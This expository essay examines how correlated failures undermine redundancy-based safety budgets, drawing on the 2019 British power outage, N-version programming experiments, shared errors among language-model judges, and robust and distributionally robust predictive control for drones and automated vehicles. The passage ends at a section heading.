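On the afternoon of 9 August 2019, the largest single loss that the British grid operator had to plan for was 969 MW, from a group of three generators near Saltend. The operator held enough reserve to cover a loss of 1,000 MW, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020). At 16:52, lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London, and the line's protection cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. Lightning had struck another line two minutes earlier without any loss of power.

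This time the grid lost a good deal of generation within about a second. Hornsea 1, an offshore wind farm, lost most of its output because its turbine controllers responded incorrectly to the voltage disturbance. At Little Barford, a gas power station connected at one end of the struck line, a steam turbine shut down after its three speed sensors gave conflicting readings. Many small generators on local networks also switched off, because their protection systems treat certain sudden changes in the supply as a sign that they have been cut off from the main grid. Some responded to the lightning fault itself, and others to the rapid fall in frequency that followed.

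| Time after the strike | Loss | Size (MW) | Total so far (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within about 1 second | Small generators, reacting to the fault | 150 | 150 |
| | Hornsea 1 wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| | Little Barford steam turbine | 244 | 1,131 |
| | Small generators, reacting to the falling frequency | 350–430 | at least 1,481 |
| Over the next minute or so | Unexplained shortfall | 100 | at least 1,581 |
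| | First Little Barford gas turbine | 210 | at least 1,791 |
| | Small generators and others, at 49 Hz | 200 | at least 1,991 |

The reserve stopped the frequency from falling further at 49.1 Hz after 25 seconds. But all of the reserve was already in use when the first gas turbine tripped, and the frequency began to fall again.

When the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, relays on the local networks automatically disconnected blocks of customers to bring demand down towards the remaining supply. This load shedding cut off 892 MW, about 4% of national demand, and 1.15 million customers lost power. The frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within 0.2 seconds and reached 50 Hz within five minutes of the lightning strike. All customers had power again within 45 minutes, though the disruption to trains lasted longer. The UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August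 9th 2019?* suggests that load shedding saved the system from complete collapse. It gave the national grid only about 350 MW of relief, apparently because about 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same moment.

Hornsea and the steam turbine together lost 981 MW, just within the 1,000 MW reserve, and the small generators took the loss past it. The event was therefore more complicated than two failures exceeding a budget of one. Ofgem estimates that, over the whole event, the small generators lost between 1,300 and 1,500 MW, compared with 1,378 MW at the two large plants. No single small generator would have mattered to an N-1 plan, but a shared protection setting made many of them fail together, like one very large power station.

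The operator knew about this risk, but it generally counted the small generators' reaction to a fault only in bad weather or when it judged the extra protection worth the cost. Ofgem calculated that if a different fault had hit both circuits of the line serving the Saltend generators that day, the loss, including the small generators, would have been at least 1,600 MW, well beyond the reserve. The standard lists faults on double lines among its events, so the reserve was inadequate even for some listed events. Ofgem nevertheless found no breach by the operator that contributed to the outage.

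The official accounts disagree about whether the two large failures were independent. The grid operator ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) describes them as independent though coincident with the lightning, and therefore "extremely rare". Ofgem's preliminary view was that the network fault caused the turbine's false speed readings, although nobody had found the root cause. Bell writes that the same fault triggered both losses. The timing strongly supports this view, because even if a plant trips unexpectedly ten times a year, the chance that it does so in any given second is about one in three million.

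### What the regulator changed

The companies behind the two plants each agreed to pay £4.5 million to an industry fund. Ofgem called for a faster and perhaps wider programme to change the small generators' protection settings. It also asked the operator to review the security standard, including the costs and benefits of holding reserve against simultaneous losses.

One result was a regular report in which the operator estimates how likely various losses are and what it would cost to protect against them, then decides which ones to cover. The operator, now called NESO, still covers every loss that starts at a single generating unit or similar connection, but doesn't buy enough reserve for every simultaneous loss. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) reconsidered this policy and kept it. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) explains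 that covering all the remaining events would double spending on the main fast-acting reserve and require more capacity than the market can supply.

NESO proposed to buy 200 MW more of the fast reserve. It calculated that this would cut the risk of the frequency falling below 49.2 Hz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23 years. Ofgem rejected the plan in December 2025 and asked for clearer evidence, including on how NESO had estimated the probabilities. Ofgem approved the plan in May 2026 after NESO supplied a further report.

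This seems a sensible way to choose a budget, since it compares the price of robustness with the remaining risk. But the risk figure depends on how often large losses coincide, which is the hardest part to estimate. NESO's staff told Bell that they count the occasions in six years of records when two or more units tripped within ten minutes of each other. If an event happens once in 23 years on average, a six-year record has about a 77% chance of containing none. Bell concludes that simultaneous events are too rare for anyone to have high confidence in their probabilities.

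Bell also notes that NESO's method seems to treat a simultaneous event as a combination of faults at power stations, even though the 2019 outage began with a fault on the network. Every British event that led to load shedding in the past 20 years involved correlated losses. Future events could come from sources that barely existed in 2019, such as large numbers of car chargers switching on in response to the same price signal.

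### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Running three copies of a program gives little protection against bugs, because all three copies contain the same ones. Chen and Avizienis therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification. A voter compares the outputs and takes the majority answer. With three versions, the budget is again one, since the system gives the right answer if at most one version fails.

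The calculated benefit is large if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent.

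The programs failed on the same inputs even though they shared no code. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in similar ways, and some inputs are hard for everyone. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the team, in later work on the same programs, traced most of the coincident failures to a small number of fault types.

Avizienis and several former students replied that the result reflected how the programmers had worked. Their own experiments had given different results, and they argued that versions could fail independently if teams followed best development practice. Knight and Leveson answered that this was a conjecture that needed its own evidence. They seem right about the burden of proof. A better process may well reduce shared mistakes, but a safety calculation that assumes independence holds only if they are extremely rare.

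Les Hatton's reply is more persuasive. He argued that several versions can be worth having even if their failures are correlated, because the majority may still be right much more often than any one version. His case assumes that voting helps by a larger factor as the individual versions improve, but data from other experiments suggest that this may not hold. Knight and Leveson themselves concluded only that engineers should use the method with care and include dependent errors in the reliability analysis.

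### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers now have large language models check one another's work, often on the assumption that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

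One collection, Helm, contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The other collection, from the company HuggingFace, contains the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Agreement there was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Two Helm models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

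Kim and colleagues used a regression to find what predicts this agreement. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 on HuggingFace, the only collection with that information. After allowing for these factors, two models on Helm that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. More accurate checkers make fewer mistakes, but they may share a larger proportion of them.

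Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, since a tempting wrong option would attract people too. Any error in the answer key also makes every model that answers correctly appear to share a mistake. A budget on failures requires the chance that both models are wrong, but the measure only shows how often they agree when they are. It is more relevant to voting, where wrong answers are less harmful if they differ.

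Studies from 2026 that test voting directly report discouraging results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models judging other models' outputs carried about as much information as two independent judges. The panel didn't meaningfully beat its best member, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

A panel's value levels off as it grows because its judges' errors are correlated. If every pair of judges has error correlation ρ, a standard formula says that an average of n votes is about as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Nine judges are then worth two independent ones when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ, or about 2.3, independent judges. The paper's own estimates of this ceiling range from 2.3 to 3.1, depending on the dataset. Correlated errors also break the square-root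 law behind small budgets.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went against it, because models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider, which fits the small effect of company that Kim and colleagues saw on Helm. Using a different kind of system may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models that score work against a list of criteria, and found that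 their errors were correlated too. Possible reasons include shared training data and unstated conventions in the human grades, but the paper's data can't separate them.

### Three checkers that each miss 1%

Suppose three checkers inspect every item, and a fault gets through only if all three miss it. The system tolerates any two misses, so its failure budget is two. If each checker misses 1% of faults and the misses are independent, all three miss a fault with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

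Now suppose that half of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a type of fault that none of them learned to recognize. These faults make up 0.5% of the total and always get through. Each checker also misses about 0.5% of the other faults independently, so the chance that all three miss the same one is roughly one in eight million. The overall probability that a fault gets through is therefore almost exactly 0.5%, or one in 200. That is 5,000 times the figure for independent checkers, although each checker still misses 1% of faults. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would leave the probability at about one in 200.

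Three checkers still have half the miss rate of one here, so Hatton's point holds, but the one-in-a-million claim doesn't. That figure is also very sensitive to shared misses. If just one in 10,000 of each checker's misses had a cause common to all three, another one in a million errors would get through, doubling the risk.

Real blind spots are probably less absolute than this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a more gradual model, in which each language model has a hidden score on each question:

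Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ

U is a factor that all the models share, such as how easy the question is, and ξⱼ is model j's own random variation. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A model makes an error if its score falls below a threshold. If the thresholds are set so that each checker misses 1% of faults, and the hidden scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, all three checkers miss about 370 faults in a million. That is fewer than the 5,000 in the first version, but still about 370 times as many as if the checkers erred independently.

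### Data on joint failures

Each checker's individual failure rate can't distinguish these cases, because it is 1% in all of them. Telling them apart requires a record of which checkers failed on the same item, which makes strong dependence easy to find. Among 100,000 faults, each checker misses about 1,000. A second checker should miss about ten of those if the misses are independent, but about 500 if half have a shared cause.

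Ruling out weak dependence takes much more data. To be 95% confident that fewer than one fault in a million gets past all three checkers, a tester would need about three million test faults without a single triple miss. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the reliability levels life-critical software requires. They also think subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

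The test cases also have to include the conditions under which things fail together. Even a large amount of data from calm weather would have shown little about how British generators react to lightning. Studying every disturbance, including those that caused no outage, and recording everything that tripped may be more informative. This was difficult after the 2019 outage because most local network companies logged generation only every half hour and couldn't say for certain which small generators had tripped, or why.

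Evidence that components look different only partly substitutes for evidence that they fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) separately measures how differently programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs. The second measurement is what matters for a budget on failures. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately, and their programs still failed on the same inputs.

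When data on joint failures are too scarce, a cautious planner counts components with a plausible common cause of failure as one, as the British standard does with two circuits on the same towers. This can greatly raise the failure rate the planner has to assume. If all three checkers might share a blind spot of unknown size, the manager can rely only on the 1% miss rate of a single checker, which is 10,000 times the rate if the three missed errors independently.

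## Why robust predictive control is overcautious, and how its sets are narrowed

A controller that flies a drone or runs a chemical plant decides again every few seconds or faster, after measuring the result of its last decision, whereas a manager who connects heaters or buys reserve power decides once, before seeing the outcome. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model to plan a few steps ahead, applies only the first step, measures the result and plans again. The horizon is the number of steps in each plan.

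Robust MPC adds an uncertainty set, a bounded set that the designer assumes contains the disturbance at every step, such as a push from the wind. In *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, Mayne (2015) accepts a plan only if the system stays within its constraints for every sequence of disturbances from that set.

Robust predictive control can be overcautious for three reasons. The disturbance set may be larger than the real disturbances require. The plan may ignore the corrections that the controller will make later. And the designer may calculate only roughly where disturbances can take the system, and a rough estimate must err on the large side to be safe. The cause matters because shrinking an oversized disturbance set improves performance but may leave real disturbances outside it. Planning for feedback and calculating more accurately also improve performance, without changing which disturbances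 the set covers.

### What a plan loses by ignoring feedback

Suppose a drone has to stay within 1 metre of a target height. Write x for its height above or below the target. At each step the controller moves the drone by u and the wind moves it by w, which is at most 0.1 in either direction. The height at the next step is

x⁺ = x + u + w

If the controller fixes all its moves in advance, it can't correct for a gust after it hits, so after k steps the height may be off by up to 0.1k metres. After ten steps the error can reach 1 metre, which equals the limit, so an acceptable plan must aim for exactly zero at that step. After eleven steps the possible error exceeds the limit, so no plan of that length is acceptable.

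A real controller wouldn't have this problem, because it would see the drone drifting and push it back. To include those corrections in the plan, write z for the planned height, v for the planned move and e = x − z for the error. Suppose the controller always adds a correction that removes half of the error, so that u = v − 0.5e. The error then follows

e⁺ = 0.5e + w

An error of at most 0.2 becomes at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 at the next step, so a drone that starts on plan never strays more than 0.2 metres from it, however long the horizon is. The planned height can be anything between −0.8 and 0.8 metres. With the same disturbance set but no feedback, the plan had no room to vary the height after ten steps.

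Engineers call the band around the planned path a *tube*, so this method is called tube MPC. *Real-Time Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance* (2026) gives the procedure for a spacecraft. Before the flight, the designer calculates the tube's radius, tightens the limits on the spacecraft's position by that amount, and reserves enough thrust for the largest correction. During the flight, the controller solves an ordinary planning problem with the tightened limits, then applies the planned thrust plus the correction. For the drone, the largest correction is half of 0.2, or 0.1. If its motors can move it by at most 0.3 per step, the plan can use only 0.2.

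A controller that keeps replanning also needs *recursive feasibility*, which means that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will exist at the next step, whatever the disturbance. The usual proof takes the old plan, drops the step just applied and adds a new one at the end. The steps in between were already safe for every disturbance in the set. To make the added step safe as well, *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (2026) requires each plan to end in a terminal set, a region where simple feedback keeps the system within its limits from then on. For the drone, this set could be planned heights between −0.4 and 0.4. Halving the planned height at each step keeps it in that range and takes a move of at most 0.2, which is within the motors' spare capacity.

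The radius of a tube with fixed feedback is proportional to the size of the disturbance set. If the wind could move the drone by 0.5 per step, the tube would have a radius of 1, leaving no useful plan. *Anytime Primal–Dual Certification of the Maximum Disturbance Radius in Robust MPC* (2026) uses this proportionality to find the largest disturbance set that a controller can handle from its current state. This limit is useful to an operator, but like the "inverse robustness" of a chemical plant, it describes only what the design can tolerate and gives no information about the wind.

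### When errors grow

In the drone example, errors without feedback only add up. In many systems they also grow, because a small difference in state now leads to a larger one later. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) use a bound that allows for this growth. They train a neural network to imitate a robust MPC controller, because the network runs much faster on small hardware. They treat the difference between the network's output and the original controller's as a disturbance, and design the original controller to tolerate it.

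Let L be the largest factor by which one step can magnify the difference between two states. If a single disturbance shifts the state by at most r, then after n steps without feedback the error is at most

r × (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

When L is 1, the bound is nr, as in the drone example. When L is 1.1, the bound after 30 steps is about 164r, rather than 30r.

If a system's limits are 100r from its target, a plan without feedback can extend 100 steps ahead when L is 1, but only 25 when L is 1.1. Alsmeier and colleagues point out that margins that ignore feedback may keep growing as the horizon lengthens and, in extreme cases, leave no acceptable plan.

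The formula is also a rough approximation, because it assumes that every step magnifies the error by the largest possible factor, whatever the error's direction. If a system magnifies errors in one direction and shrinks them in another, the formula ignores the shrinking. The resulting margin is large partly because the plan ignores feedback and partly because the formula describes the system's whole motion with a single number.

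### More accurate tubes and what they cost to compute

The drone's controller removes half of each error, a fraction its designer chose in advance. A planner could instead choose the corrections along with the plan. Sieber, Bennani and Zeilinger (2021), in *A System Level Approach to Tube-based Model Predictive Control*, compare fixed feedback with *disturbance feedback*, in which the planner decides how strongly each future move will respond to each earlier disturbance. Disturbance feedback is less conservative, but the number of variables grows with the square of the horizon. For a system with six disturbances and two controls, a 20-step plan has 40 control values and another 2,280 numbers that set the strength of the responses.

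Sieber and colleagues propose a compromise in which a response depends only on how long ago the disturbance happened, so the number of variables grows in proportion to the horizon. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (Chen and Doerschel, 2026) uses the full version. In the paper's simulations, the full version found acceptable plans from more starting states than a tube with fixed feedback, and performed better on average.

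Tubes with fixed feedback also differ in how accurately they bound where the system can go. Köhler, Andina and colleagues compared several methods in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019), using a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper. The controller had to move the mass back and forth between positions 0 and 1 while keeping it between −0.1 and 1.1. All the methods bounded the error around the same 14-step plan. The table gives tube size as a multiple of a fixed reference shape, in which the position differs from the plan by at most 0.1.

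| Method | Variables | Inequality constraints | Tube size at the end of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homothetic tube: fixed shape, many extra variables to track its growth | 18,173 | 18,228 | 0.75 |
| Flexible tube: each face moves separately | 266 | 1,092 | 0.83 |
| Köhler and colleagues' method: fixed shape, one number for its size | 30 | 1,092 | 0.87 |
| Simplified version of their method | 30 | 336 | 2.48 |
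| Nominal MPC, with no tube | 14 | 84 | none |

The robust method that needs the least computation is much too rough. Its tube ends at a size of 2.48, but the terminal set in this test requires a final size of at most 1, so the method would have ruled out a plan that the others accept. At the most computationally demanding end, going from 30 variables to 18,173 shrinks the tube by only 14%. Köhler and colleagues warn that these trade-offs depend heavily on the problem, and a system with two states is an easy case.

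The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle in practice. Mayne argues that some proposals for robust MPC are too complex and demanding for the process industries, which are the largest users of MPC. He explains that a big attraction of ordinary MPC is that the controller only has to find a short list of moves for its current state, which is much easier than working out a rule that covers every possible state. Robust planning with feedback has to find rules again, and since nobody can search over all possible rules, researchers restrict them to simple forms with a few adjustable numbers. Fixed feedback is about the simplest of these forms, and the results for the mass and spring suggest that it doesn't have to be very wasteful.

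### A budget on disturbances over time

Even a good tube is wide enough to allow for wind pushing at full strength in the same direction at every step. An obvious idea is to apply Bertsimas and Sim's Γ over time, assuming that at most Γ steps in a plan bring a full gust.

How much the budget reduces the worst-case error depends on the feedback. If the drone's moves are fixed in advance, a budget of three gusts cuts the possible error after ten steps from 1 metre to 0.3. If the controller halves the error at each step, the same budget cuts it only from 0.2 metres to 0.175 (three gusts in a row, adding 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025), because the feedback has already removed most of the effect of older gusts. A budget over time is therefore most useful for systems that correct errors slowly, such as a heat store or a drone with weak motors.

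Slow systems are also the ones for which replanning can cause problems. Suppose the motors can move the drone by only 0.02 per step. If a full gust could arrive at every step, no position would be guaranteed to keep the drone within its limits, because each gust would push it 0.08 further than the motors could correct. With a budget of three gusts over the next ten steps, it can safely hover at 0.7, since in the worst case the gusts would push it exactly to its limit of 1.

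Now a gust arrives and lifts the drone to 0.8. The old plan is still safe, because at most two gusts remain. But suppose the controller replans with a fresh budget of three. It must now allow for gusts at each of the next three steps. Even if the motors push down as hard as they can, the height may reach

0.8 − 3 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.04

The controller finds no acceptable plan, even though everything that has happened is within what the designer allowed for. It fails because the new plan must withstand three more gusts after the one that has already happened, and the old plan did not cover a total of four.

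The proof of recursive feasibility explains the failure. It reuses the rest of the old plan, which is safe only if every sequence of disturbances the new plan must survive continues one that the old plan already covered. A separate limit on each step meets this condition, because the limits on later steps don't depend on earlier disturbances. A budget over time meets it only if the controller subtracts each gust from the budget as it happens. Once the budget is down to two gusts, the drone can stay at 0.8 and the plan remains feasible.

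A budget that limits how many quantities can reach their extreme values within a single step avoids this problem, because it can reset every period and nothing has to be carried over. Jiang, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Robust Dispatch of Combined Heat and Power Systems*, combine such a budget with tightened constraints to schedule heat and power supplies. They use a budget because solar output and the various loads are unlikely to reach their extremes at the same moment.

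Tracking a budget over time is difficult, partly because the controller can't observe gusts directly. It has to estimate w from the difference between the measured and expected heights, so an error in the model or the sensor looks like a gust. If the cap applies to any ten consecutive steps, the controller also has to record when each gust happened, because old gusts stop counting.

A more serious problem is that once three gusts have used up the budget, the controller plans as if no more can come, and it may let the drone hover right at the limit. But gusts often arrive in storms, so a fourth may be more likely just after the third. This is the common-cause problem from power grids again, with one cause linking moments in time instead of power stations. A designer who uses such a budget should probably keep some margin after it runs out, even though the mathematics doesn't require one.

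### Narrowing the set by measurement

An engineer often doesn't know a system's exact parameters, such as the stiffness of a spring. A robust controller has to allow for every value in each parameter's range, and this can take up more of the safety margin than disturbances do. But unlike a gust of wind, the stiffness stays the same from one step to the next, so the controller can learn about it while running.

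*Set-membership estimation* does this by elimination. After each step, the controller discards every parameter value that no allowed disturbance could reconcile with the measurement. Suppose a system follows

x⁺ = ax + u + w

where a is a fixed number between 0.5 and 1.5 and w is at most 0.1 in either direction. The controller sets u to zero and sees x go from 1 to 0.9. The disturbance can account for at most 0.1 of the result, so a must lie between 0.8 and 1.0. At the next step x goes from 0.9 to 0.85, which is possible only if a lies between about 0.83 and 1.06. Only values between 0.83 and 1.0 fit both measurements, so two steps have cut the width of the range from 1 to 0.17.

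This procedure never discards the true value a*, as long as the original range contains a* and the disturbance bound is correct. The real system produced each measurement, so x⁺ − a*x − u is exactly the disturbance that occurred. That disturbance was within the bound, so a* is consistent with every measurement and is never removed. Replacing the remaining values with a simpler set that contains them all, such as a box, can only add values, so a* stays in the set.

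The proof also assumes that the equation has the right form and that a* stays constant. Köhler and colleagues show that when a* can drift slowly, the controller can still use old measurements, provided it widens the set derived from each one by the most a* could have moved since that measurement.

Some measurements don't narrow the set of possible values of a. If x is only 0.05, a disturbance of 0.1 can hide almost any value of a, and the controller learns nothing. A controller that holds a system perfectly still therefore stops learning about it. Some methods deliberately move the system to gain information, which somewhat reduces performance.

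Köhler and colleagues tested this kind of learning on the mass and spring. The controller started with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the damping constant and 0.5 to 1.5 for the spring constant. The true values were 0.3 and 0.5, each at one end of its range. A force of up to 0.2 also disturbed the mass. At every step, the controller used the last ten or so measurements to recalculate the range of possible values for each parameter. It then used the smaller parameter set to calculate a smaller tube.

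The set shrank steadily as the mass moved back and forth, and the mass followed its target much more closely than under the same controller without learning. Updating the set added only about 2% to the computing time. This is a large improvement for so little extra computation, but it comes from one simulated system in which the disturbance bound was correct.

Learning worked so well here partly because parameter uncertainty adds more to the tube than the disturbance does. With the paper's constants and the mass held at position 1, parameter uncertainty adds 0.146 at each step and the disturbance adds only 0.058. With the original parameter ranges, the tube settles at about 0.95, just under the limit of 1. If the controller knew both parameters exactly, the tube would be roughly a quarter of that size. Learning the parameters would help much less in a system where disturbances made up most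 of the uncertainty.

Narrowing a parameter set also works well with replanning. Every model in the new set was already in the old one, so the old plan covers them all. A budget over time breaks this condition. Köhler and colleagues still had to prove that each new tube fits inside the old one, because the controller also recentres its model as it learns. Their proof works only if the set keeps its shape, so they use a cube whose sides shrink together. A parameter that is hard to estimate then keeps the whole cube large, even if the controller has estimated the others precisely. They leave open whether the proof extends to boxes with sides of different lengths.

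### When the disturbance bound is wrong

Set-membership estimation shrinks the parameter set by relying more heavily on the disturbance bound. Suppose the designer in the last example had assumed disturbances of at most 0.02, although the true limit was 0.1 and the true value of a was 0.95. When x went from 1 to 0.9, the controller would have computed a range for a of 0.88 to 0.92, which is narrow but excludes the true value.

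The next measurement, from 0.9 to 0.85, would have required a to be between about 0.92 and 0.97. No value fits both measurements, so the set would be empty. An empty set is useful because it proves that some assumption is wrong. But the set may become empty late or never, and until it does, the controller uses a set that excludes the real system.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning*, tested wrong disturbance bounds on a simulated robot arm with a flexible joint. Their controller starts without the numerical values in the robot's equations and works out which ones are consistent with 25 steps of recorded data. Each of four disturbances was between −0.01 and 0.01, so the sum of their squares was at most 4 × 10⁻⁴. Wei and colleagues ran the controller with this correct bound, a low bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a high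 bound of 2 × 10⁻³. Because these bounds apply to squares, the low one allowed disturbances up to about a quarter of the true maximum size, and the high one up to a little over twice that size.

With the low bound, the arm oscillated strongly. Wei and colleagues say this happened because the bound did not cover all the disturbances, which made the set of models built from the data unreliable. If the disturbances were spread evenly over their range, about 97% of them would have exceeded the bound. The optimization still returned a controller, so a designer who checked only the solver's output might not have noticed the problem.

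With the high bound, the controller was overcautious. The method stops recalculating its feedback once the arm is inside the region around the target where disturbances within the assumed bound could move it. A larger bound makes that region larger, so the arm could be inside it from the start. The controller then used one fixed feedback rule throughout and performed worse than with the correct bound. Both errors reduced performance, but only the low bound also invalidated the guarantee. The results are plots without numerical performance measures, so they don't show which error reduced performance more.

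In the same paper, the method found no controller with only ten steps of data. Performance improved as the amount of data increased to a moderate level, then got worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that longer recordings contained more runs in which the robot's motion diverged, and that these made the set less accurate. In principle, more measurements can only eliminate more models, but the method uses a conservative approximation of the set of surviving models, which is probably how extra data could do harm. Each step also took 0.13 to 0.15 seconds to compute, longer than the 0.1 seconds available, so the controller couldn't yet have run a real robot at that speed, which is the sort of difficulty Mayne had in mind.

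### A set of probability distributions

A hard bound on the wind is difficult to justify, because a stronger gust is always possible. Many controllers therefore use a chance constraint and calculate their margins from the average and spread of past disturbances. These statistics may be wrong, so *distributionally robust* control uses an uncertainty set of probability distributions. The controller has to keep the risk of violating the constraint low for every distribution in the set.

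*Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (Sun, Cescon and colleagues, 2026) uses a set containing every distribution of disturbances whose mean and covariance are close enough to the nominal ones. (The covariance describes how widely the disturbances vary and how they vary together.) The distributions can have any shape, and gusts can be arbitrarily strong if they are rare enough. The designer chooses the radius of the set, and the extra safety margin grows in proportion to it. The designer calculates the margins before the flight, so they don't make the controller's planning problem harder.

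They tested the controller on a simulated four-rotor drone flying into the corner between a wall and the floor while a steady wind pushed it towards both. In the nominal statistics, the wind averaged zero. The allowed violation rate was 20% for each limit at each step. The controllers used a stricter condition, that the average of the worst 20% of outcomes be within the limit. This accounts for how far the drone goes past a limit as well as how often.

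The table shows results from 2,000 simulated flights with the true wind at the edge of the set. The violation rate given is the highest for any limit at any time.

| Controller | Highest violation rate | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, which trusts the nominal statistics | 14% | 0 |
| Baseline with a larger assumed spread | 9.2% | 0.7% |
| Distributionally robust | 0.45% | 17.4% |
| Baseline given the true mean and covariance | 3.2% | 1.1% |

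The baseline stayed below the allowed rate of 20%, but it broke the stricter condition because its worst 20% of outcomes averaged about 1 centimetre beyond the wall. Increasing the assumed spread helped only partly, because a steady wind pushes the drone the same way every time, which a margin for random variation doesn't fully cover.

The robust controller met the condition in every test, including some in which the wind's statistics were 50% further from the nominal ones than the set allowed. But it was clearly overcautious. It stayed an average of 0.45 metres from the wall, while the baseline stayed 0.10 metres away, and even its worst 20% of outcomes averaged 0.34 metres from the wall. One reason is that uncertainty about the wind builds up over many steps. For the end of each plan, Sun and colleagues use a bound whose radius for the drone's accumulated error is about 27 times the radius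 for a single step.

This controller avoids the problem that replanning causes for budgets. Its margins depend on the time since take-off, and it doesn't reset them when it replans. So if it finds an acceptable plan at the start, it will find one at every later step. But the risk limit applies only to the chance of hitting the wall as calculated at take-off. After an unlucky series of gusts, the chance from then on may exceed the limit.

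The guarantee also requires the disturbances at different steps to be independent. It covers a steady wind, which only changes the average, but not a gust that lasts several steps. The baseline method can cover disturbances that are correlated over time if their statistics are known. The robust version gives up that protection but tolerates wrong statistics.

Most of the 17.4% came from not knowing the wind's true mean and covariance. For a controller that knew both and met the same condition, the figure was 1.1%. Better measurements could therefore remove much of the difference, by justifying a smaller set around a more accurate estimate. Sun and colleagues set the radius by hand in this test and leave choosing it from data to future work.

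## Automated driving: how badly may other road users behave?

Other drivers react to an automated car, unlike the wind around a drone, and the car has to move before it knows how they will react. The car ahead could stop suddenly, and any pedestrian on the pavement could run into the road. The uncertainty set for an automated car therefore defines how badly other people may behave before the car's safety guarantee no longer holds.

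### Two vehicles at a crossing

In *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026) simulated an automated vehicle and a human driver approaching the same crossing on different roads. Each starts 15 metres away at 20 km/h. Once a second for six seconds, the human either brakes hard or drives on. The probability of each choice depends on how soon the human and the automated vehicle will each reach the crossing. The automated vehicle plans a response to each of the 64 possible sequences of choices.

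All the controllers have an exact model of how the human brakes and drives, but they have different information about the probabilities. The fully robust controller doesn't use probabilities and has to keep its distance in all 64 cases. Another controller is given the true probabilities and is allowed up to a 10% risk of coming too close. It serves as a benchmark, because no real vehicle could have this information. The distributionally robust controller has the same 10% limit, but it builds its set of distributions around an estimate from recorded choices, and the set shrinks as more choices are recorded.

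A violation means the two come within 3 metres of each other. It needn't be a collision, because the simulation treats each as a disc with a radius of 1 metre, and the discs touch only when their centres are 2 metres apart. The percentages below are probabilities that Börve and colleagues calculated by applying the true distribution to each plan, rather than counts of simulated runs. The cost penalizes braking, accelerating and straying from 20 km/h.

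| Controller | Vehicle crosses first | Human crosses first | Violation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully robust | 1.71% | 98.29% | 0% | 188.6 |
| Distributionally robust, 1,000 records | 50.00% | about 50% | about 0% | 45.3 |
| Distributionally robust, 1 million records | 50.31% | 49.57% | 0.12% | 30.5 |
| Distributionally robust, 1 billion records | 55.90% | 42.88% | 1.22% | 24.4 |
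| Given the true probabilities | 58.76% | 38.32% | 2.92% | 18.9 |

The first thousand records cut the cost by three quarters with almost no violations. Most of the cost of full robustness therefore came from protecting against sequences of choices that almost never happen. After that, a million times more data only about halved the cost. Börve and colleagues suspect that their mathematical bounds are too cautious.

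The guarantee behind these sets is weaker than the low violation rates suggest. The paper's theorem gives a minimum probability that the true distribution lies in the set for a given traffic situation. With the constants from this test, that minimum is at most about 94% with a billion records and 69% with a million. With a thousand, the theorem guarantees nothing. The controller with a thousand records probably avoided violations simply because its set was so large. The test also assumes the human has only two options, both known in advance.

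### A safe distance with a proof

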